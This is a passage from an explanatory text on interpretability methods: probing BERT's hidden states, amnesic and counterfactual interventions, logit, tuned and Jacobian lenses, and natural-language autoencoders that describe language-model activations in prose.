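*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the basic units either. If a direction had a fixed meaning, increasing the activation along it should only strengthen the same effect. In a network with nonlinearities, the increase can also switch later neurons on or off. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 1), where a is the activation along the direction. When a is 0.8, the neuron outputs 0. When a is 1.6, it outputs 0.6 and begins to affect later layers.

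The proposed alternative is to study polytopes, regions of the activation space in which the same set of ReLU units is on. In the two-unit network used earlier, h1 switches on or off at the line x1 + x2 = 0, and h2 at the line x1 = x2. These lines divide the inputs into four regions. Where both units are on, the output is 3·x1 + x2. Where only h1 is on, it is 2·x1 + 2·x2. The network applies one linear formula within each region, so a direction has the same effect throughout a region but may have a different effect in the next.

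These boundaries come from the network's own weights, whereas the features in a dictionary depend on a second training run. But a layer with 512 ReLU units has up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of units that are on or off, so few inputs would share exactly the same region. To find a region for lamps or plural nouns, a researcher would have to group similar regions, and the result would depend on how similar they had to be. Regions are also harder to define in BERT, because its activation function, GELU, changes smoothly and has no exact point at which a neuron switches on.

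## What can be decoded from BERT, and what BERT uses

Most of the studies described so far start with a unit or a direction and look for whatever activates it, whereas in probing a researcher first chooses a property to look for, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from BERT's hidden states, while keeping BERT's own weights fixed.

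The simplest probes are linear. A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes Ah + b, which gives a score for each category, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher trains A and b on sentences in which people have marked the right answers, then tests the probe on other sentences. With only two categories, the probe amounts to a direction and a threshold.

A probe's accuracy means little until we compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained linear probes on BERT-base's final hidden states. The probe for 12 parts of speech was right for 92.3% of words, while guessing would be right for 31.8%. The probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right for 93.5%, but guessing would be right for 86.1%. The part-of-speech probe therefore avoids 89% of the errors that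 guessing would make, and the entity probe avoids only 53%.

BERT's training included no grammatical labels. People supplied them afterwards, and only the probe learned from them. A probe's success may therefore reflect something BERT learned from raw text, something the probe learned from the labels, or both.

### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for whole parse trees instead of single labels. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs with fleas scratch", "dogs" depends on "scratch", "with" depends on "dogs", and "fleas" depends on "with". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "fleas" and "scratch" are three links apart even though they are next to each other.

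The probe is a matrix B. For two words with hidden states h_i and h_j, it predicts the tree distance as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

The predicted distance between two words is the squared length of the difference between their vectors, after B has transformed it. Training adjusts B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true tree distances across all pairs of words in each training sentence.

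Suppose hidden states had four coordinates instead of 768, and the four words had these values:

dogs = (0, 0, 0, 5)
with = (0, 1, 0, −3)
fleas = (0, 1, 1, 4)
scratch = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The last coordinate might carry something unrelated to syntax, such as how common the word is. A matrix B that keeps the first three coordinates and drops the fourth recovers the tree exactly:

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
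|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, with | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| with, fleas | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| dogs, scratch | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| dogs, fleas | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| with, scratch | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| fleas, scratch | 3 | 19 | 3 |

The example also shows why squaring helps. Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the other steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the ends of a three-link path is 3. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than unsquared ones.

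The probe's predicted distances are inexact, so a program turns them into a tree by choosing the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of true links it finds. Linking each word to the next finds two of the three true links in "Dogs with fleas scratch" and 48.9% of those in the newspaper sentences that Hewitt and Manning used. The probe found 79.8% from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large.

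The best random baseline scored 59.8%. It passed word vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent layers, through a recurrent layer with random weights. Because this is a random version of ELMo rather than BERT, the gap of 20 points is only a rough guide to what BERT's training added. ELMo's word vectors without any context scored 26.8%, which suggests the probe can't build trees from the words alone.

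Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree, which is 0 for "scratch" and 3 for "fleas". This probe identified the top word in 88.0% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the random baseline. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone can't represent both the direction and the type of a link, such as subject or object.

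The probe also needs only a fraction of BERT's hidden state to recover syntax trees, since its scores stopped improving once B's output had 64 to 128 dimensions. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation of the work for general readers, gives examples in which the probe kept a subject and its verb close together in the tree even as the number of plural nouns between them grew. Other links in those trees were wrong, including some that attached "the" to a verb.

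The amount of syntax found in BERT's hidden states can depend on the tool, so the structural probe's score does not measure how much syntax BERT contains. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with a conventional parser of the same size, also trained on hidden states, and the parser found 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English.

### From layer to layer

Probing each layer separately shows where a property becomes easy to decode. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues compared BERT with a traditional language-processing pipeline, which identifies parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom. They found roughly the same order in BERT's layers.

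van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, found a similar progression in BERT models that they had trained further to answer questions. Probes could identify kinds of named entity relatively early. They did best in later layers at recognising that two expressions referred to the same thing, or at naming the relation between two entities. The ability to tell which sentences were relevant to the question came last. Further training hardly changed the results for entities and relations, so BERT seems to have learned most of this from its original tasks.

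The researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. For the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", an early layer grouped words about schools apart from words about countries. A middle layer put "detention" near the countries that use it, and the last layers separated "detention", the answer, from everything else. These plots are weaker evidence than the probes because they come from individual examples and discard most of the 768 dimensions, but clustering the full vectors gave matching groups.

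A probe for part of speech can score higher on one layer than on another just because words are easier to recognise there. "Of", for example, is always a preposition, so a probe can label it correctly just by recognising the word. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) examined newer language models and found that a linear probe could identify the input token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle. A probe that relied on recognising words would therefore tend to score higher on early layers, whether or not those layers encoded any grammar.

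### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe can do by recognising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. If "dog" gets label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined

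selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This selectivity measures a probe, unlike the selectivity index, which measures a unit in an image classifier. A high value means the probe does much better with real labels than with arbitrary ones.

They ran a similar test on dependency links, randomly assigning each word a rule for what to attach to: itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last word. The hidden states came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, not from BERT.

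| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Links, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Links, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points but made it far better at memorising. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. So a large probe can score well while relying very little on grammar in the hidden states. However, a probe's score on random labels shows only that it could have memorised words when trained on real labels.

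The ranking of ELMo's layers also depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to recognise there. The probe scored 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, so judging by accuracy alone, training on context would seem to have taught ELMo almost nothing about parts of speech.

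Other researchers doubt that control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that a lookup table with no learned weights would solve the control task almost perfectly, and that the task looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, it rose from 71.2% for the trained layer to 75.7% for the untrained one. Both results show that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe.

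Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes them as a baseline for probes and warns that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe has used the property or something correlated with it.

### Information that was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also have a more basic objection to asking whether BERT "encodes" a property. It rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is a sentence, Z is a property of it, and h(X) is what BERT computes from the sentence, then

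I(Z; h(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

Here I is mutual information, measured in bits. Suppose half of all subjects are plural, and every sentence makes clear whether its subject is singular or plural. The sentence then carries one bit about its subject's number, so BERT's hidden states can carry at most one bit about it. A network with random weights carries the full bit if it gives different sentences different hidden states.

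BERT therefore can't add information about grammar to a sentence. Any such information that a probe finds in BERT was already in the sentence, and a sufficiently powerful probe could find it there. Elazar and colleagues explain that if the aim is to measure this information, the argument favours the most accurate probe, however complex. This contradicts the advice to keep probes small.

The usual reply is to judge a representation by how easily a probe can extract the property from it. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but it can't be read without the key. Pimentel and colleagues themselves proposed ease of extraction as an alternative, and Voita and Titov (2020) measured it by counting the bits needed to transmit the probe and the labels. For example, a table that records whether each of 10,000 nouns is singular or plural takes 10,000 bits, and it grows with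 the vocabulary. A direction with 768 weights of 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits, however many nouns it covers.

Ease of extraction also matters within BERT. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state's coordinates, so it can extract a property that lies along one direction in a single step. By this standard, training contributes by moving information into a form that later layers can use.

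### Clusters without a list of categories

Probes can find only the categories that researchers choose to look for. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead grouped the hidden states before naming any categories. Their clustering method starts with every word occurrence in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. People then described what the members of each group had in common, which produced 174 concept labels.

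Some groups matched ordinary grammatical categories. Others were based on meaning, such as words for kinds of animal or for demographic groups, and some combined meaning with grammar or word form. A part-of-speech probe would miss a group of animal words, for example, because it could only classify them as nouns. Groups in the lower layers mostly reflected word form, while those in the higher layers reflected relations in meaning.

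The groups come from BERT's hidden states rather than a grammar book, so they are better evidence of the distinctions BERT makes. But people still name the groups, and people also found patterns in the top sentences for random directions. Two words can also be close together in a hidden layer without any later layer using that closeness.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether BERT uses a property. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Researchers run a similar test on image classifiers by removing units, but Elazar and colleagues removed directions. In the earlier example, the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) gives a reading of 2.6 for the activations (3, 1). Subtracting 2.6 times w leaves (1.44, −1.08), which gives a reading of 0.

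Removing one direction is seldom enough, because another may carry the same information. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than guessing. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Removing so many directions might harm BERT regardless of what information they carried, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. The results below are for BERT's final layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

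| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
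| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but BERT doesn't use, though this holds only in the final layer and for unmasked words. A linear probe found them with 83% to 85% accuracy, when guessing would score about 59%, yet removing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. For masked words, removing them from the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and removing them from the middle layers did the most harm. BERT may have finished using them by the final layer.

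Elazar and colleagues found no relationship between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions worsened when they removed it. But they tested only six properties, so they could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because one clear exception is enough to show that BERT need not use a property that a probe can read.

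BERT relies on part-of-speech information more to predict grammatical words than to predict nouns. When the researchers removed this information for masked words, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions such as "and" and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT began to put content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it replaced 200 with nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 afterwards.

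For masked words, a probe could identify parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing this information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. The early layers may contain rough information about the masked word's part of speech that later layers depend on, even though a probe can't decode it well.

### A more careful removal

The figures for dependency links are not very informative, because INLP removed 738 of 768 directions and BERT would hardly work after losing that many of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on three of the properties with gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the one from the average of all other hidden states to the average for that category. LEACE also removes few directions,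 and provably leaves no linear information about the property.

| Visible words, 94.1% before removal | Dependency links | Parts of speech, 45 | Parts of speech, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as either | 94% | 94% | 94% |

In this repetition, INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, removing each property did more damage than removing random directions. These results still support the original conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency links, but they put the damage from removing the links at 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

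Random directions may still be too easy a comparison. In a version of the test with masked words, removing 41 random directions left the hidden states with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, while removing 41 directions by mean projection left them with 0.81. Some of the extra damage from mean projection could therefore come from the larger change to the hidden states.

To address part of this problem, both teams ran another control in which they gave the correct labels back to BERT as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If the removal had destroyed a lot of other information, the labels shouldn't repair the damage. Accuracy recovered to 87.1% after INLP removed dependency links, and to 96.8% after mean projection removed them. Elazar and colleagues found that giving labels to an intact BERT raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, to around 97% or 98%, so 96.8% is close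 to a full recovery. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but the differences between the methods are large.

These methods can remove only information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of the information for words that weren't masked. So if performance drops only slightly after a property is removed, BERT may not have used the property, or later layers may have rebuilt it.

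### Changing a property

An experiment can also change a property instead of deleting it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues edited BERT's information about whether a word is inside a relative clause. In the sentence "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT treated that position as part of the clause, it should predict a verb that agrees with "officers" instead.

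The edit pushes a hidden state to the other side of a probe's boundary. With the direction and activations used above, subtracting 5.2 times w instead of 2.6 times w gives (−0.12, −3.16), and the reading changes from 2.6 to −2.6. The rest of the hidden state stays the same. In experiments, edits like this shifted BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in the direction that English grammar predicts. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on others.

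This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the hidden state wouldn't be expected to push the verb towards the right noun. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used a similar approach with structural probes for tree distance. They edited hidden states so that the probe decoded a different parse of an ambiguous sentence, and found evidence that some BERT-based models use something like tree distance in their predictions, which the probe's accuracy alone couldn't show.

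### Probe scores and behaviour in newer models

If probes measure how well a model has learned grammar, models with better probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 language models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the structural probe and two related ones on each model, after subtracting the input word vectors so that the probes couldn't rely as much on word identity. They then gave each model 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence in each pair the model assigned a higher probability.

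The structural probe's scores explained only about 5% of the differences in accuracy between models, and even this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The probes were no better at predicting accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which ought to depend on the sentence's syntax tree. They did predict accuracy on words such as "himself", but Agarwal and colleagues give that result little weight because a control probe for similarity in word meaning was also closely related to one of the grammar tests.

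They also looked at individual sentences from the hardest tests. For subject-verb agreement, they checked whether the probe had linked the subject to its verb and whether the model had preferred the right sentence. The two matched only 40% to 60% of the time. If they were unrelated, a probe that found the link in 60% of sentences and a model that was right in 80% would still match 56% of the time.

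These results are evidence against using probe scores to rank models. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside any one model, because all 32 models might use syntax and differ in accuracy for other reasons. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) treats it as established that a model may not use information that can be decoded from it, and describes a broader shift from probing models to intervening on them to find representations.

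Probe accuracy also doesn't reliably show how much of a hidden state a property takes up. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score doesn't show that speaker identity takes up more of the model's activity, because the two tasks are different. The paper proposes an "encoding probe", which predicts the hidden states from known properties rather than the reverse.

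Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens with ones from another image changed the model's answer. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. The replacements can't show what the middle-layer tokens carry. It might be part of the count or an intermediate signal that later layers need to compute it.

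## Reading internal states in the vocabulary of the output

A probe needs labels that people supply after training, but every network's output matrix is already trained to turn the final hidden state into a score for each output label. A transformer's hidden state has the same number of coordinates after every layer, so we can apply the output matrix to an earlier state and see which words would score highest if the network stopped there. Researchers call this the logit lens, because a score before softmax is called a logit.

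### Applying the output matrix early

For a hidden state h after any layer, the calculation is

scores = U · norm(h)

U is the output matrix, with one row for each vocabulary item, and norm is the network's final normalisation. Each score is the dot product of the normalised state and one item's row.

Suppose a language model is completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Its hidden states have two coordinates, its vocabulary has three words, and normalisation scales a vector to length 1. After a middle layer, the state is (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The last layer adds (5, 2), giving (8, 6), which normalises to (0.8, 0.6).

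| Word | Row of U | Middle score | Middle probability | Final score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (0, 5) | 4 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.27 |
| eight | (5, 0) | 3 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.72 |
| ant | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The model answers "eight", but the top word in the middle is "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Reading internal states in the vocabulary of the output can work because each layer adds to the same vector. Whatever a layer adds along the row for "spider" counts towards the final score for "spider" unless a later layer cancels it.

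But training applies the output matrix only to the final state, so earlier layers can use other directions for the same word. Suppose an early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and a later layer's additions rotate every state by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The logit lens wrongly gives "eight" a score of 5 and "spider" a score of 0 when applied to the early state. If we rotate the early state by 90 degrees before applying the lens, "spider" scores 5 and "eight" scores 0.

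The tuned lens learns a correction like this for each layer, trained to make the early state predict the model's final output as well as possible. In the example, the final output is "eight", so the tuned lens might learn to turn a state for "spider" into "eight". The lens would then produce "eight" from its own learned association, even if the model had not yet worked out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output.

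BERT's output stage passes the hidden state through an extra nonlinear layer before the output matrix, so the formula above fits GPT-type models better.

### Words in the weights

The output matrix can also map a network's weights to words, without any input text. The words that score highest for a feed-forward neuron's fixed output vector are the ones the neuron directly promotes. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to neurons' incoming weights and the attention weights.

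Most of the experiments used GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million weights. For about 5% of its neurons, the top 100 words for the incoming weights and the top 100 for the output vector shared at least 15 words. Two random lists of 100 from a vocabulary of about 50,000 would share 0.2 words on average. The shared words often concerned one topic, such as months or the media. But the published examples all come from this 5%, so they don't show how clear a typical neuron's words are.

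Dar and colleagues also trained the top layers of a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in its weights into the vocabulary. The top words included "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", although the training labels distinguished only two classes. These words appeared in the weights that read from the hidden state, but not in those that write to it.

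#### Aligning two BERTs

Two separately trained networks have no shared numbering for their hidden units, but they can share a vocabulary. Suppose one network is a rotated copy of another, so that a rotation Q turns each output vector v into Qv and each word's row e into Qe. Then

(Qv) · (Qe) = v · e

Every word still gets the same score, even though all the coordinates have changed. Answering Sweeney's question "which neuron is this?" requires a fixed coordinate system, and a shared vocabulary provides one.

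Dar and colleagues used this method to compare two BERT-base models trained from different random starting weights. They scored each weight vector against every vocabulary item, then correlated these scores between the models. They averaged the correlations for each pair of layers and matched the layers one to one to maximize the total. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. When the researchers compared the weights directly, without the vocabulary, the matches looked random.

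Separately trained BERTs seem to encode similar information about words at similar depths. But the test compares whole layers, so it doesn't show that any single neuron has a counterpart in another model. The layers might also match for a simple reason, such as a similar bias toward common words in their weights.

A second experiment used the vocabulary to translate hidden states from GPT-2 medium into the coordinates of the smaller GPT-2, and fed them to the layers trained on film reviews. Three of 11 runs reached an accuracy of about 70%, and the others did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing. The translation can therefore preserve some information about sentiment, but not reliably.

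The words for incoming weights also depend partly on the researchers' choice of method. Strictly, projecting these weights requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, the table of word vectors. Dar and colleagues found that the top words from the standard inverse represented the whole vector poorly, so they used the embedding matrix itself. This made short lists of words more useful, and the words still come from the network's own parameters.

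### Class labels inside vision transformers

Vision transformers have an output matrix too, with one row for each class of image. During training, the network applies it only to the final state of a CLS token, which collects information from the tokens for the image patches. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to the patch tokens as well, after every layer. They scored each result by how high the correct class came in the ranking:

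identifiability = 1 − (classes ranked above the correct one) / (all classes)

If 50 of 1,000 classes rank above the correct one, the score is 0.95. A score of 1 means the correct class came top.

In the last of ViT-B/32's 12 layers, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens, compared with about 0.1% by chance. In six other models, the figure ranged from 52.1% to 90.4%, and the highest was for a model with only 100 classes. Average identifiability rose from layer to layer in all of these models.

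These class labels can reflect more than what is in a patch. When Vilas and colleagues stopped patch tokens from exchanging information through attention, the share of tokens that scored highest for the correct class fell from 60.7% to 0.12%. With attention intact, the correct class came top for 71.9% of tokens from patches showing the labelled object and 56.2% of tokens from background patches. When they removed the object's patches from the input, it still came top for 38.7% of the background tokens. If a token for a patch of grass scores highest for "zebra", its state may favour that label only because zebras often stand on grass.

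Projecting an internal state onto a classifier's output classes can show a training label forming inside the network, but it measures only how strongly the state favours each class. If we could project VGG-16's airplane unit onto the network's output labels, for example, we might get "airfield" or "hangar", but never "airplane", because the labels are all scenes.

A vocabulary can express far more, because it includes words for parts, qualities, topics and steps in an argument. It also changes what "beyond the labels" means. "Spider" is one of a language model's output labels, but it is not the label for the sentence about legs, so finding it in the middle of the calculation gives us information that the sentence's label does not.

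Vilas and colleagues also point out that many language models, unlike vision transformers, use the same vocabulary for input and output, so it makes sense to look for words in both the weights that detect patterns and those that affect the prediction. A vision transformer takes in image patches and outputs classes, so the patterns its neurons detect may not be interpretable as classes.

### The Jacobian lens

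Gurnee and colleagues wanted a correction for earlier layers that would not learn to guess the answer, so they calculated one from the model itself. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, it gives the change in each coordinate of a final hidden state for a small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. The lens for a layer is

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)
scores = U · norm(J · h)

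where h(t) is the hidden state at token t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of text. In the earlier example, where a layer turns every state through 90 degrees, J would be that same turn. If J leaves the state unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

A state might promote a word in one sentence only because of something else in that sentence. Averaging over many contexts removes most of these effects and leaves the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call such a state verbalizable.

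The lens was tested on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. In about the first third of the layers, the top words were mostly meaningless. In the last few layers, they were predictions of the next token. In the layers between, the top words often named things that appeared in neither the input nor the output. For the sentence about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in that order. The logit lens showed much of the same content but was less reliable, especially in earlier layers.

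#### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers swapped pairs of them. The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. The researchers measured how much of the hidden state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Sonnet's top answer then changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like this produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates worked at layers about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed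 "8".

A state that functions as "China" should also work for more than one question. The researchers replaced the "France" state with the "China" state in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present under the lens before the swap, especially numbers.

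#### Whose words they are

The Jacobian lens has no separately trained interpreter that could add knowledge of its own. Its directions affect the model's output by construction, so swapping them should change which word the model outputs. The leg example is better evidence because nothing in the method links the direction for "ant" to the number 6, so that link has to come from the model.

There is less support for treating the exact word read from a state as its meaning. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a language model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long". The state therefore seems to carry something that the model can express in either language, and "big" is one possible word for it.

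The lens also shows only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attempt to plant instructions in a model's input, appears as two separate words, and a person has to recognise that they belong together. If the lens gives "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how they are related. At some positions, the researchers could not interpret the top words.

### States outside the verbalizable part

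Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of the hidden state these words account for. Because there are more words than coordinates, as in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, they allowed only a few words at a time, usually up to 25, and only in positive amounts. After subtracting what random directions would explain, these combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the layers they measured.

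To find out what the rest does, they built representations of concepts without using the lens, for example by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied China in different ways. They then split each representation into a verbalizable part and a remainder, and swapped each separately. One experiment prompted the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The other used questions that involved an unspoken intermediate step.

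| What they swapped | New item among the top five words | New answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with verbalizable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder made up most of each representation but had much less effect than the verbalizable part. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the verbalizable part in later layers. In the first experiment, they scaled every change to the same size, so the results show which directions have more effect at equal strength, not how much each normally contributes.

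Other tasks hardly depended on the verbalizable part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" under the lens. The model then answered French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

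In a similar test, the model continued text with a fixed line width. It broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared under the lens, and swapping one number's direction for another's had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have some information about line length in both cases, but it seems to put that information into a verbalizable form only when the task requires it.

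Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token also impaired some tasks much more than others. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected sentiment judgments and multiple-choice answers. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the verbalizable part mainly related to syntax and bookkeeping.

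However, the boundary depends on the lens. A concept without a single-token name may fall outside it even if the model could describe the concept in a phrase. In the early layers, the researchers can't tell whether verbalizable content is absent or the lens fails to find it. The models studied are large and predict the next token, so the results don't show that BERT has a similar division.

### Translating activations into sentences

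Natural language autoencoders describe a hidden state in a passage of text rather than one token at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to work as a pair. The verbaliser receives one hidden state from a target model and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then attempts to rebuild the state from the description alone. Both start from the target model's weights.

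Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measured accuracy as

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the states)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average state, and a score of 1 is perfect. If the variance is 1 and the error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

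This objective does not require the descriptions to make sense to people. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text, and first trained both models on the resulting summaries. This first stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted through the rest of training. So the form of the descriptions, and some assumptions about what belongs in them, come from the translator.

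#### Tests of the descriptions

The two models might still have developed a private code in which ordinary words carried hidden signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

They also tested whether editing a description could change the target model's behaviour. At the end of a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the description of Opus 4.6's hidden state mentioned a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words too, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state. This worked about half the time, and some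 of the successful rhymes were awkward. Replacing the original state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

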